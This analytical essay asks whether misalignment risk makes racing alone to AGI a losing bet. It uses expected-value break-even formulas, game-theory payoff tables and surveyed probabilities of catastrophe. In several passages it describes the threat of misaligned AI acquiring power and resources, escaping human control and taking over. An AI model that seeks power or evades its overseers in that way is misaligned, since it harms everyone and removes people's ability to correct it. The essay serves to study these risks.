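# Whether misalignment risk makes winning an AGI race alone a losing bet

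## What is the bet on winning an AGI race alone?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all of the thinking work that matters to an economy or a military. Much of the US debate over who should build it treats the matter as a race with China. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first, and the White House put "Winning the Race" in the title of its 2025 AI Action Plan. Such proposals assume that whoever finishes first will be better off. Some researchers disagree. They argue that nobody yet knows how to keep control of such a system, so a state that wins alone is betting that it will gain a very large prize rather than cause a catastrophe for itself and everyone else.

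### The prize and the catastrophe

Definitions of AGI differ in how capable a system must be. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) requires a system to match the most competent humans in every cognitive domain, from mathematics to literature. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people in almost every kind of thinking. Arguments about racing tend to move from AGI to superintelligence, because AGI could take over AI research and its successors might then improve very quickly. Several formal models of the race are strictly about superintelligence.

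The prize is so large because the winner could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to dominate every other state. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024) that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological lead of 20 to 30 years in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition barely matched Iraq in troops and tanks, but it won the ground war in 100 hours, with 292 dead against at least 20,000 Iraqis. Aschenbrenner expected automated researchers to fit a century of military development into less than a decade, which might even let the leader destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they could fire. But this is far from settled. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the advantage may come only from being a long way ahead, and a rival who can steal the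 model or sabotage the data centre may never fall that far behind.

The catastrophe begins with misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. A system may form a slightly wrong idea of what its makers want, and the gap can widen as the system grows more capable, according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025). Since power and resources help with almost any goal, a capable system with the wrong goals may well try to acquire them. Loss of control means that people can no longer constrain or correct the system. A superintelligence that escapes control endangers its owner, the owner's rival and everyone else.

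Expected value is the usual tool for weighing such a bet: multiply the worth of each outcome by its probability, then add up the results. Write W for the value of a safe win, D for the size of the loss in a catastrophe and q for the probability of catastrophe. A lone win, in which one state reaches AGI first, outside any joint project, and keeps the gains, is then worth

(1 − q) × W − q × D.

Suppose a safe win is worth 10, a catastrophe is worth −100, and carrying on without AGI is worth 0. If the chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent, winning alone has an expected value of 9.5 − 5 = 4.5, so the bet is a good one. At 20 per cent the expected value is 8 − 20 = −12, and the state would do better to carry on without AGI. These numbers are invented, but any version of the argument needs values for the same quantities.

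In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers train their models, how well they can inspect them and whether they will hold them back when something looks wrong. That seems right, but racing is still a bet. If care lowers q, haste raises it, so a state deciding whether to race is partly choosing its own odds.

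### Five games

What a state can expect also depends on its rival. In the simplest version of the problem two states each choose either to race or to hold back, which leaves four possible outcomes for each of them:

- a lone race, in which it races and the rival holds back
- mutual restraint
- a mutual race
- yielding, in which it holds back and the rival races

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices where neither side would gain by changing only its own choice. It can be a bad outcome for both sides. If neither side chooses at random, the equilibria depend only on how the two sides rank the four outcomes. Five rankings come up in the debate.

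| Game | Each side's ranking, best to worst | Nash equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | lone race, mutual restraint, mutual race, yielding | mutual race |
| Assurance game | mutual restraint, lone race, mutual race, yielding | mutual restraint; mutual race |
| Chicken | lone race, mutual restraint, yielding, mutual race | one side races and the other yields |
| Deadlock | lone race, mutual race, mutual restraint, yielding | mutual race |
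| Harmony | mutual restraint, lone race, yielding, mutual race | mutual restraint |

(Harmony allows other orders too. All it needs is that restraint is the better choice whatever the rival does.)

The assurance game, also called the stag hunt or trust dilemma, differs from the prisoner's dilemma only in the order of each side's top two outcomes, but this changes what a treaty has to do. A treaty needs penalties in a prisoner's dilemma because each side would cheat even if it were certain that the other would comply. In an assurance game, each side wants to comply as long as the other does, and the difficulty is finding out whether the other does.

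*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 blog post, uses nuclear weapons to illustrate both a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game. A side loses 1 by building a bomb, but can take 2 from an opponent that has none. A lone builder therefore nets 1 and its opponent loses 2, while if both build, each loses 1 and they reach a standoff. Each side does better by building, whatever the other does, so the decision to build is a prisoner's dilemma. The decision to fire is an assurance game. A side that strikes first loses 2 to retaliation, which is worse than the 0 of peace. But if the enemy is going to strike anyway, a side loses 4 by striking and 5 by waiting, because its strike destroys some of the enemy's missiles. If no strike could weaken the enemy's reply, neither side would have any reason to fire, and the game would be harmony.

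Misalignment risk can shift the AGI race between games in much the same way. This example keeps the invented values from above and sets L, the value of losing safely to a rival, at −4. It gives each side an even chance of winning when both race, and assumes for now that the risk is the same however the race goes. With no risk, a mutual race is worth 3 to each side, the average of 10 and −4. That is more than the 0 from mutual restraint, so the game is deadlock. At a risk of 5 per cent, a lone race is worth 4.5, mutual restraint 0, a mutual race −2.15 and yielding −8.8, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. At 20 per cent, a lone race falls to −12, a mutual race to −17.6 and yielding to −23.2. Mutual restraint is still worth 0 and is now the best outcome, so the states are in an assurance game.

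An early essay on AI coordination, from 2018, set out all of these games except harmony. It used the same formula for payoffs in all four, the probability of a beneficial AI times its value, minus the probability of a harmful AI times its cost. Its numerical example of an assurance game is actually a harmony game, because each side does better to hold back even when the other races (−4.91 against −10.1 for one side, −7.49 against −10.4 for the other). This happens because the essay adds the second racer's risk to the first racer's, so joining a race makes catastrophe more likely. In the calculations above, a second racer adds no risk, because only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe and it is equally risky whoever builds it. The choice between these assumptions can determine whether it makes sense to race when a rival does.

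### The dispute since 2024

Aschenbrenner acknowledged the danger and wanted the United States to build a lead long enough to use part of it for safety work. He rejected the hope of a treaty, which he said "seems fanciful". He argued that a government that takes AI seriously enough to fear it will also see that falling months behind could mean falling behind for good. Each side would be tempted to break out of an agreement and would expect the same of the other, so any arms control would be "extremely unstable". Much of this argument depends on states preferring to race alone over every other outcome. A state that expected its own victory to end badly might still fear a rival's breakout, but it would have much less to gain from breaking out itself.

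Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, attacked that ranking. He mainly criticized Amodei's plan for a coalition of democracies to scale up AI quickly and use its lead to get other countries to accept its terms. *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024) distinguished an arms race, in which the winner ends up better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either one finishes. Tegmark called the AGI race a suicide race because, he argued, people are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to align or control it. He also thought that a Western rush to build AGI would virtually guarantee a Chinese one, with both sides cutting corners. He proposed instead that each government, out of self-interest, forbid uncontrollable AGI at home and press ahead with "tool AI", meaning systems that people can control. *Max Tegmark on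 AGI Manhattan Project* (Tegmark, 2024) made the same charge a month later against the commission's proposal to Congress.

If catastrophe were certain whenever anyone finished, Tegmark would be describing a kind of harmony game. Holding back would be the better choice against a restrained rival and would make no difference against a rival sure to finish. Few people claim certainty, though, and the replies challenged his argument on that point. One commenter under *The Hopium Wars* argued that racing could still be rational for the United States despite a substantial risk of an AI takeover, depending on how likely a takeover is, how bad it would be for the United States if China got controllable AGI first, and whether China would hold back if the United States did. An American government highly confident that China would race regardless might do best to race "even if AGI takeover is highly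 likely". Another commenter added that some leaders would accept a chance of losing control if the alternative was the other side taking over, and that a country could adopt safety standards for consumer products while pursuing AGI in secret.

Tegmark argued in the same discussion that neither government has an interest in disempowering itself, and that leaders have not yet understood the payoffs. A leader who thinks loss of control is close to certain has reason to accept this argument, but one who puts the risk at 10 per cent and regards a rival's victory as intolerable has little reason to.

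Both readings remain in use. Abraham, Kavner and Moon at RAND, an American policy research organisation, titled their paper *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, whereas Katzke and Futerman (2025) call the contest for superintelligence a trust dilemma. Amodei's position has shifted somewhat. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he calls for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that work on the risks can keep up, though he still warns that declining to build the technology may leave it to authoritarian powers.

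The fact that companies and governments are hurrying to build AGI doesn't prove whether racing is in their interest. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, compares them to chess champions playing hard at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. She also compares them to cities pulling wooden horses through their gates. Each city fears that its enemies will get the bigger horse, and none knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers.

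### Three separate questions

Some of the disagreement comes from people answering different questions. One is whether a lone win is worth having at all. Answering it means comparing a lone win with a world in which nobody builds AGI, so only W, D and q matter, not how badly a state would fare under a victorious rival. Tegmark's "suicide race" is mainly an answer to this question.

*Is a lone win better than a joint project?* A state could also build AGI together with its rivals and share the gains. A lone win can be well worth having and still be worth less than a joint project. In the example, a lone win at a risk of 5 per cent was worth 4.5, while a joint project that split the prize evenly and carried no risk would be worth 5. Any real project would carry some risk, and a state would also consider its outside option, which is what it can expect if it stays out of the project or leaves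 it. That option may be a lone win, but it may equally be a race against whoever remains.

Racing can still be the best reply to a rival who races, because the state can no longer choose mutual restraint. At a risk of 20 per cent, a lone win was worth −12, a losing bet. Against a racing rival, however, the same state gets −17.6 by racing and −23.2 by yielding, so it would race even if it judged the odds correctly. On these assumptions, it faces the same danger either way, and racing gives it an even chance of being the winner if the technology turns out to be safe.

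Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma in which a state gets 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for a mutual race and 0 for yielding. To account for the dangers of racing, they then lower the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1. They say that only the order of the payoffs matters, and this change leaves the order intact, so racing is still the better choice whatever the rival does. Their conclusion that racing serves nobody's interest therefore has to depend on a claim outside the table, that a state's own conduct affects whether its rival races. They remain undecided about what a state should do if its rival is certain to race.

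## How likely must catastrophe be before a lone win is not worth having?

Suppose every rival has agreed to hold back and is doing so. One state can still build AGI alone or go without it, and nobody will overtake it while it decides. Real states are rarely that secure, but this case isolates the temptation to break an agreement. If a lone win is not worth having even here, no state has a reason to break a pact to get one.

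### The break-even risk

Carrying on without AGI is worth 0, so the two options are equally good when

(1 − q) × W − q × D = 0.

Collecting the terms in q gives W = q × (W + D), and therefore

q = W / (W + D).

This is the break-even risk, the probability of catastrophe above which the state does better without a lone win. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* derives the same formula by finding the risk at which the race changes from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game. Above that risk, mutual restraint replaces a lone race as the state's most preferred outcome.

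The break-even risk depends only on the ratio of D to W. If a catastrophe is exactly as bad as a safe win is good, the break-even risk is 50 per cent. If it is nine times as bad, the risk is 10 per cent, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1 per cent. In the running example, W is 10 and D is 100, so the break-even risk is 10/110, or 9.1 per cent, which is why the bet was good at a risk of 5 per cent and bad at 20 per cent.

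L, the value of losing safely to a rival, does not appear, because the project can end only in a safe win or a catastrophe while the rival holds back.

The post uses this result against Hunter Ash, who argued in 2026 that deterrence cannot work for AGI "unless your P(doom) is well north of 50%", where P(doom) is someone's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe. Ash reasoned that a country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, but people who fear AGI think that building it is equivalent to firing a weapon. A side that held back would have nothing to retaliate with if the other side secretly built an aligned system. The post replies that the 50 per cent figure is right only if catastrophe is no worse than winning is good. This reply works for a state's own temptation to cheat, but Ash was mostly worried about the rival cheating, and there L matters a great deal.

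The formula also depends on restraint being worth exactly 0, which the post describes as nothing happening if neither side builds. If restraint is worth R instead, the break-even risk becomes (W − R)/(W + D). A state that expects to build AGI later with better safety methods might put R at 5 in the running example, which would lower its break-even risk to 4.5 per cent. A state that expects decline or some other disaster if it holds back might put R at −5, and its break-even risk would rise to 13.6 per cent.

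Even when building AGI now is better than never building it, waiting may be better still. Suppose the risk is 5 per cent now but would be 2 per cent after some years of safety research. Building now is worth 4.5 and building later is worth 9.8 − 2 = 7.8, so the state should wait unless it would lose more than 3.3 from the delay. A risk below the break-even therefore makes a lone win better than never building AGI, but doesn't show that the state should build it now. A state with no racing rival is in the best position to wait.

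### How much worse is catastrophe than winning is good?

The post calls a ratio of nine "pretty conservative", because catastrophe would mean a complete loss of human control over the future and probably extinction. It describes a ratio of 99 as plausible. It offers little further argument. Nobody can measure the ratio, and it is hard to see what kind of argument would settle it. Saying that a catastrophe is nine times as bad as a safe win is good is equivalent to saying that one would refuse the gamble at any risk above 10 per cent. The formula translates one judgement into the other, which helps to catch inconsistencies. Someone who thinks extinction is hundreds of times as bad as victory is good, yet would accept a 5 per cent risk of it, has to revise one of those judgements.

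One way to fix the ratio is to assume, as Katzke and Futerman do, that states are rational actors who put survival first. A state that cares only about surviving would not risk destruction for any other prize. But a safe win might itself help the state survive by removing other dangers, such as nuclear war. If it would remove all of them, the state should accept a lone win whenever the risk of catastrophe is lower than its risk of perishing without AGI. Its break-even risk is therefore above zero, but it may well be small. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, cites a project in which AI systems forecast an 8.5 per cent chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2050. Part of that risk comes from AI itself, and many such catastrophes would leave most states standing.

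Valuing the far future above everything else doesn't by itself favour either racing or restraint, because the same arithmetic applies. A commenter under the post suggested that winning could matter as much as doom or more, because the winner could use the resources of the whole reachable universe for its own values, whereas "Doom just kills everyone." The commenter noted that this depends on what would happen if nobody built AGI. If humanity has a 90 per cent chance of reaching a flourishing far future without building it now, a safe win adds only the missing 10 per cent, while a catastrophe destroys the 90. The loss is nine times the gain, so the break-even risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent. If humanity's chance without AGI is only 50 per cent, the break-even risk rises to 50 per cent.

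Leaders may also weigh their own chance of a longer life. The same commenter noted that building superintelligence quickly could decide whether an individual decision-maker dies of old age or lives more or less for ever. Suppose a leader has 20 years left, expects 1,000 from a safe win and cares about nothing else. A safe win would add 980 years and a catastrophe would take away 20, so the break-even risk is 98 per cent. Few people are that selfish, but giving even modest weight to living longer could greatly raise the risk a leader would accept. The post's author replied that government decision-makers mostly aren't thinking about life extension, though the heads of AI companies might be. The commenter expected governments to start thinking about it at about the time they start taking existential risk seriously, since both follow from taking superintelligence seriously.

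Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, has come close to stating his personal payoff in public. In July 2025 he said that AI would most likely turn out well, but that if it did not, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). A 2023 essay in Time argued more generally that the payoffs for one player can differ from those for society, and that researchers and investors chasing fame and fortune may care far more than others about who wins. A break-even risk calculated for a whole nation is therefore only partly meaningful, because the choice depends on the threshold of whoever makes it. Still, a leader hoping for a very long life has some reason to be patient if no rival is racing, since the only personal drawback of a five-year delay is the chance of dying in the meantime.

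Some people think a rival's victory would be nearly as bad as extinction. Their fear doesn't affect the calculation if the rival is certain to hold back, but if the rival might not, it lowers the value of restraint. Suppose there is a 25 per cent chance that the rival will build AGI alone if the state holds back, and that the rival's system would be as risky as the state's own. With L at −4, the break-even risk in the running example rises from 9.1 to 12.8 per cent. With L at −90, it rises to 30 per cent. Most of the increase to 30 per cent comes from how bad the rival's victory would be, so the value of L is worth debating.

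The commenter who raised life extension doubted that losing would be so bad. They thought the winner would be unlikely to wipe out the loser completely, and that if the two sides shared many values, most of the loser's values would probably still control the future. They also thought most people in charge of a superintelligence would produce very good futures in the long term, but conceded that those people's political enemies might fare worst in the short term. Those enemies include the leaders who would have to sign an agreement, so L could be quite different for a government and its population.

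### What surveys have asked

The post compares the bet with an old fear that the first atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. Physicists calculated before the test that the probability was small. Nobody can yet do the same for misalignment. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that experts have reached no consensus on how likely a loss of control is. So the figures in circulation are opinions on several different questions.

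The best-known surveys are already old. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, all of whom had published in leading AI venues. They ran another round in 2024, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* still listed its results as "coming soon" in October 2025. Their paper also gives results from 2022, when Karger and colleagues questioned AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records). *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives newer answers from a standing panel of experts, forecasters and members of the public, surveyed in May and June 2026.

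The last column of the table rearranges the break-even formula to show how bad a catastrophe would have to be, as a multiple of how good a safe win is, for a lone win to be worth exactly nothing. At a catastrophe risk of q, that multiple is (1 − q)/q.

| Who answered | Event | Median probability | Break-even ratio of D to W |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 19 |
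| AI researchers, 2023 | Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 10% | 9 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 262 |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% | 32 |
| Panel experts, 2026, if AI progress is slow | AI catastrophe in which over 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 2% | 49 |
| Panel experts, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | The same catastrophe | 10% | 9 |

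The medians in the first two rows cannot both be right. Any catastrophe from losing control of AI is also a catastrophe from AI advances, so the second event cannot be more likely than the first, yet its median was twice as high. Different random groups of researchers answered the two questions, and the mention of control may have brought a particular scenario to mind. The running example's break-even risk of 9.1 per cent lies between the two medians, so a government with those payoffs would race if it used the first estimate but hold back if it used the second.

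Even answers to a single wording of the question can support both decisions. The researchers' median answer to the first question was 5 per cent, but *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports a mean of 16.2 per cent, with the middle 90 per cent of answers running from 0 to 70. An expected-value calculation needs the mean, although the median is the usual summary of such a spread because a few extreme answers barely move it. The value of a lone win falls linearly as q rises, so a government that trusted every respondent equally would have to average their probabilities, and 16.2 per cent is well above the break-even risk in the example. A government need not trust them equally, however, and Grace and colleagues themselves warn that AI researchers are not experts in forecasting and that their predictions are not a reliable guide to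 the truth.

The 2026 panel comes closer to the question a state would face, because its members gave separate answers for different scenarios of AI progress. In the rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, which goes beyond AGI. The median expert thought a catastrophe was about five times as likely in that scenario as in the slow one. Optimists and pessimists agreed on one reason, which was that faster progress leaves policy and society less time to adapt. However, the panel was forecasting mass death, so a takeover that left nearly everyone alive but powerless would not count. A war that killed a tenth of humanity with AI weapons might count, even if the weapons worked exactly as their owners intended.

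None of these groups estimated q as the formula defines it, the probability of catastrophe if one state completes a project that nobody is racing. Respondents presumably pictured the world as they expect it to be, with hurried companies and criminals, so their answers are probably too high for an unhurried state. But anyone who thought AGI might never arrive would have given a lower answer to an unconditional question, which biases the answers downward. Grace and colleagues avoided the second problem in a further question, which asked everyone to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median probability of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, with extinction as the example, was again 5 per cent.

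A loose definition of catastrophe causes more trouble. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. On average, the experts gave a 21.5 per cent chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as they were. That is more than double the break-even risk of 9.1 per cent, but the survey's threshold for catastrophe included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, and a severe hurricane can cost that much. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026), an article about human extinction, nevertheless includes a chart of these results.

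D and q have to describe the same event, or else each kind of bad outcome needs its own term. Suppose a safe win is worth 10, and a project carries a 3 per cent risk of extinction, worth −100, and a 10 per cent risk of a lesser disaster, worth −30. A lone win is then worth 8.7 − 3 − 3 = 2.7, which makes it a good bet. An analyst who adds the two risks together and treats all 13 per cent as extinction would get 8.7 − 13 = −4.3 and wrongly conclude that the bet is bad.

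Estimates also depend on who answers. Before the discussion at a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience gave an average answer of 50.5 per cent to a question worded much like the first one in the table. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap between the two results partly to self-selection, and partly to changes in the wording and more than two years of progress in AI.

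### What the heads of AI companies have said

Dario Amodei of Anthropic has given the most quoted figures. He has put the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 per cent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites this estimate in its case for halting the race. Asked about P(doom) in September 2025, he gave a 25 per cent chance that things would go "really, really badly" and a 75 per cent chance that they would go "really, really well", Axios reported. He did not mention extinction or set a date in either statement. If "really, really badly" means a catastrophe on the scale of D, then at 25 per cent a lone win is a losing bet for anyone who thinks the catastrophe is more than three times as bad as a safe win is good.

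Musk has put the probability as high as 20 per cent, where the corresponding ratio is four. Other company heads avoid numbers. Sam Altman of OpenAI has called the probability "not zero", which could mean 2 per cent or 40. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has called it "definitely non-zero" and probably "non-negligible". Sundar Pichai of Google said in 2025 that the underlying risk was "actually pretty high", though he was optimistic. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, regards any figure as a wild guess but thinks doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

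The post concludes from Amodei's and Musk's figures that cooperation with China should be possible "by lab CEOs' own lights". That goes further than the evidence, because the company heads supplied only a probability, and the ratio of nine is the author's own. Their conduct doesn't reveal what ratio they would use either. A chief executive who puts the risk at 20 per cent and builds AGI anyway may think catastrophe is less than four times as bad as winning is good, or may expect competitors to build it regardless.

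Researchers at these companies have given higher figures, and *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects three. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about 50 per cent but gives no period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

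In November 2026, Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, explicitly linked the risk of AI takeover to speed. He said that developing AI by the fastest and easiest route would mean "something like a coin flip of an AI takeover", as quoted by Wilkins (2026) in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved” in One Year*. He also put the chance that misalignment would leave people dead, enslaved or caught up in the collateral damage within a year at perhaps 20 per cent. His coin-flip estimate is for a rushed project. A state with no racing rival need not rush, so it could accept that estimate and still put its own risk much lower.

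### A number to suit each side

Defensible break-even risks run from about 1 per cent to 50 per cent or more. Published estimates of catastrophe run from well under 1 per cent to the 99.99 per cent that Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, gave in Scribner's survey of opinion. The two ranges overlap almost completely, so whatever ratio a government settles on, its officials can accurately cite a respectable source on either side of the threshold. With the payoffs of the running example, an official who wants to build can cite the median AI researcher's estimate of 5 per cent, while a colleague who wants to hold back can cite the mean of the same answers, which is above the threshold.

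Most forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. The psychologist Philip Tetlock developed a way to test experts like this, but Harford points out that it fails when the prediction is that everyone dies. The forecasting project he describes, in which Tetlock is involved, tries to get round the problem by also predicting smaller losses of money and life, which people will be able to observe. Its AI forecasters put the chance that AI kills around a billion people by 2050 below 5 per cent. Until these smaller forecasts have a record, people who estimate the chance of extinction lose nothing by being wrong, and Harford notes that people also make predictions to win attention or build a reputation. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, gave 10 to 20 per cent in August 2026 and said in the same interview that anyone giving such probabilities was "really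 just making a wild guess".

Combining the guesses has not produced an agreed figure either. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a search for a reliable combined forecast, in which some of the candidates differed by more than a factor of ten. It settles instead on its author's own estimate, a 50 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. That may be sensible for one person, but a ministry that does the same will probably end up with the number its senior people already favoured.

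Kauk put Grace and colleagues' question to 241 language models. The median answer was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what people have written, including published surveys, and warns that their answers may suggest a consensus that does not exist. The estimate for a typical model also rose with price, from 7.0 per cent at the lowest prices to 13.2 per cent at the highest, so the choice of chatbot could reverse the advice in the running example.

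Governments can also state a probability of catastrophe as a bargaining move. A state that has fallen behind gains by persuading the leader that the technology is deadly, whatever it privately believes, so the leader has reason to discount the warning. The leader's own public confidence may be just as strategic. Each side needs to know whether the other's private estimate of the risk exceeds the other's private break-even, but inspectors can't check either number, even if they can look for data centres.

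## When does the risk make mutual restraint stable?

A pact to hold back is stable if neither side would gain by breaking it while the other complied. In the simplest version of the race, this happens once both states think the probability of catastrophe is higher than their break-even risk. The table shows the change in the running example.

| Outcome for a state | Risk of 5% | Risk of 15% |
|---|---|---|
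| Lone race | 4.5 | −6.5 |
| Mutual restraint | 0 | 0 |
| Mutual race | −2.15 | −12.45 |
| Yielding | −8.8 | −18.4 |

At a 5 per cent risk, racing is better whatever the rival does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. At 15 per cent, it is an assurance game. A state that broke a mutual pause would see its payoff fall from 0 to −6.5, so neither side wants to break it. But each would race if it expected the other to, because racing would then yield −12.45 and pausing −18.4.

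Mutual restraint becomes stable when the misalignment risk reaches 9.1 per cent, the break-even risk from the formula in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. Below 2.9 per cent, both states prefer a mutual race to mutual restraint, so the game is deadlock and neither wants a treaty. Between 2.9 and 9.1 per cent, a mutual race is worse than mutual restraint, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

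Mutual restraint is stable only if both states' estimates of the risk are above the upper boundary. Suppose one state puts the risk at 15 per cent and the other at 5, with the same payoffs otherwise. The optimist races whatever the other does, and the pessimist, knowing this, races too. A mutual race is then the only equilibrium, although both states would prefer mutual restraint.

### States that put survival first

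*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) concludes, without estimating the risk, that states face an assurance game. It grants two premises of the argument for racing: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are well-informed, rational actors who care above all about survival. It argues that these premises make a race extremely dangerous. A system that could overpower every army in the world would threaten its own makers as soon as they lost control of it. The first owner would also keep a decisive lead only if capabilities improved too fast for anyone to catch up, which would leave researchers the least time to develop ways of controlling the system.

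Loss of control is only one of the dangers Katzke and Futerman describe. A nuclear power that expected a rival's AI to neutralise its deterrent might attack the rival's data centres before the project was finished. They see three ways for the leader to avoid such an attack. The rival might not understand what is at stake, but then the leader has no reason to race. The leader might keep its project secret, which they consider unlikely. Or the rival might think it could win the race itself, but if it has a good chance of winning, the race is close and leaves no time to spare for safety. Even a controlled superintelligence could end liberal democracy in the winning country, because it would give the few people who controlled it overwhelming power there.

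These dangers make winning alone less valuable even if the AI does exactly what its owners want. In the running example, if war added an expected loss of 2.5, restraint would become stable at a 6.8 per cent risk of catastrophe instead of 9.1 per cent.

Katzke and Futerman call the result a trust dilemma and illustrate it with a payoff table. Each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. Read in the usual way, with the row player's payoff first, the table mistakenly gives 2 to a state that cooperates alone and 0 to the one that defects. Cooperating would then be better whatever the other state did. This would be a harmony game, which contradicts their text. Swapping the 2 and the 0 produces the game they describe. In that game, a state should cooperate if it thinks the chance of the other cooperating is more than one in nine (about 11 per cent).

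It is harder to show that states prefer mutual restraint to racing alone. Katzke and Futerman say they do if there is a "non-negligible" probability of war, loss of control or political upheaval at home. That condition is too weak for most payoffs. A 5 per cent risk of catastrophe is hardly negligible, yet in the running example racing alone is still worth more than mutual restraint. Their conclusion follows more easily for a state that cares about little except survival and is reasonably safe when it holds back.

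They themselves give an example of a state that the risk does not deter. The United States is about to develop superintelligence and believes there is a 10 per cent chance that it will lose control of it, which would threaten human survival. If it stops, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence. It considers Chinese military dominance and a loss of control equally bad, so it builds because that carries the smaller risk.

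From humanity's point of view, however, stopping looks better, because it would reduce the danger to human survival from 10 per cent to 2 if a Chinese project also had a 10 per cent chance of escaping control. Katzke and Futerman contrast the state's interest with humanity's, but a state's interest differs in much the same way from that of its own citizens, most of whom would probably live through foreign domination. They cite the physicist Arthur Compton, who thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind with the first atomic test. But in their example, even if the United States disagreed with Compton, it would do better to stop once it thought the chance of a Chinese project was below 10 per cent. Reliable evidence about China could therefore change its decision without changing its values.

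### If somebody will build AGI anyway

So far, restraint has meant that nobody builds AGI. Abraham and colleagues rule that out by assuming that exactly one of two countries will develop it. Each country chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk.

The country that finishes first gets a benefit, A. The other gets a smaller benefit, B, from adopting the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of finishing first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, less than a half. Whenever either country accelerates, both face an expected harm, c, which covers misuse and great-power instability as well as loss of control. The table gives the general payoffs, then an example with A at 10, B at 2 and x at 0.2.

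| Outcome for a country | General payoff | Example | If c = 1 | If c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It alone accelerates | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 8.4 − c | 7.4 | 4.4 |
| Both stay at baseline | 0.5A + 0.5B | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Both accelerate | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 6 − c | 5 | 2 |
| Only the other accelerates | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 3.6 − c | 2.6 | −0.4 |

A country that breaks a pact to stay at baseline raises its chance of finishing first by 0.5 − x, and finishing first is worth A − B more than finishing second. It therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. In the example, the gain is 0.3 × 8 = 2.4, so the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if c is below 2.4, while both staying at baseline is an equilibrium if c is above 2.4.

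The pact is also easier to keep when losing is less bad. If the winner shared the technology more freely, raising the second country's benefit B from 2 to 6, c would only need to exceed 1.2. A smaller c is also enough when acceleration does little to improve a country's chances of winning. With x at 0.4 and B back at 2, c would only need to exceed 0.8.

In this model, c measures only the added expected harm from haste. Suppose a catastrophe does 100 units of harm, and the risk is 10 per cent for a careful project and 12 per cent for a hasty one. Then c is only about 2, which is below the threshold of 2.4, so the countries race. A government that thinks AGI is dangerous at any speed therefore has less reason to slow down than one that thinks care would make it safe. If someone is going to build AGI regardless, slowing down is worthwhile only to the extent that it reduces the risk.

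A mutual race remains an equilibrium however large c is, because a country facing an accelerating rival loses c whichever pace it chooses. This result depends on a questionable assumption, since Abraham and colleagues subtract c from both countries' payoffs even when the slower country finishes first, although its AGI ought to be safer. If c applied only when an accelerating country won, the pact in the example would be stable for c above 3. Under that rule, for c above 12, a country would do better to stay at baseline even against an accelerating rival, because it would keep a 20 per cent chance of finishing first with the safer system.

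### If a pausing state can still win
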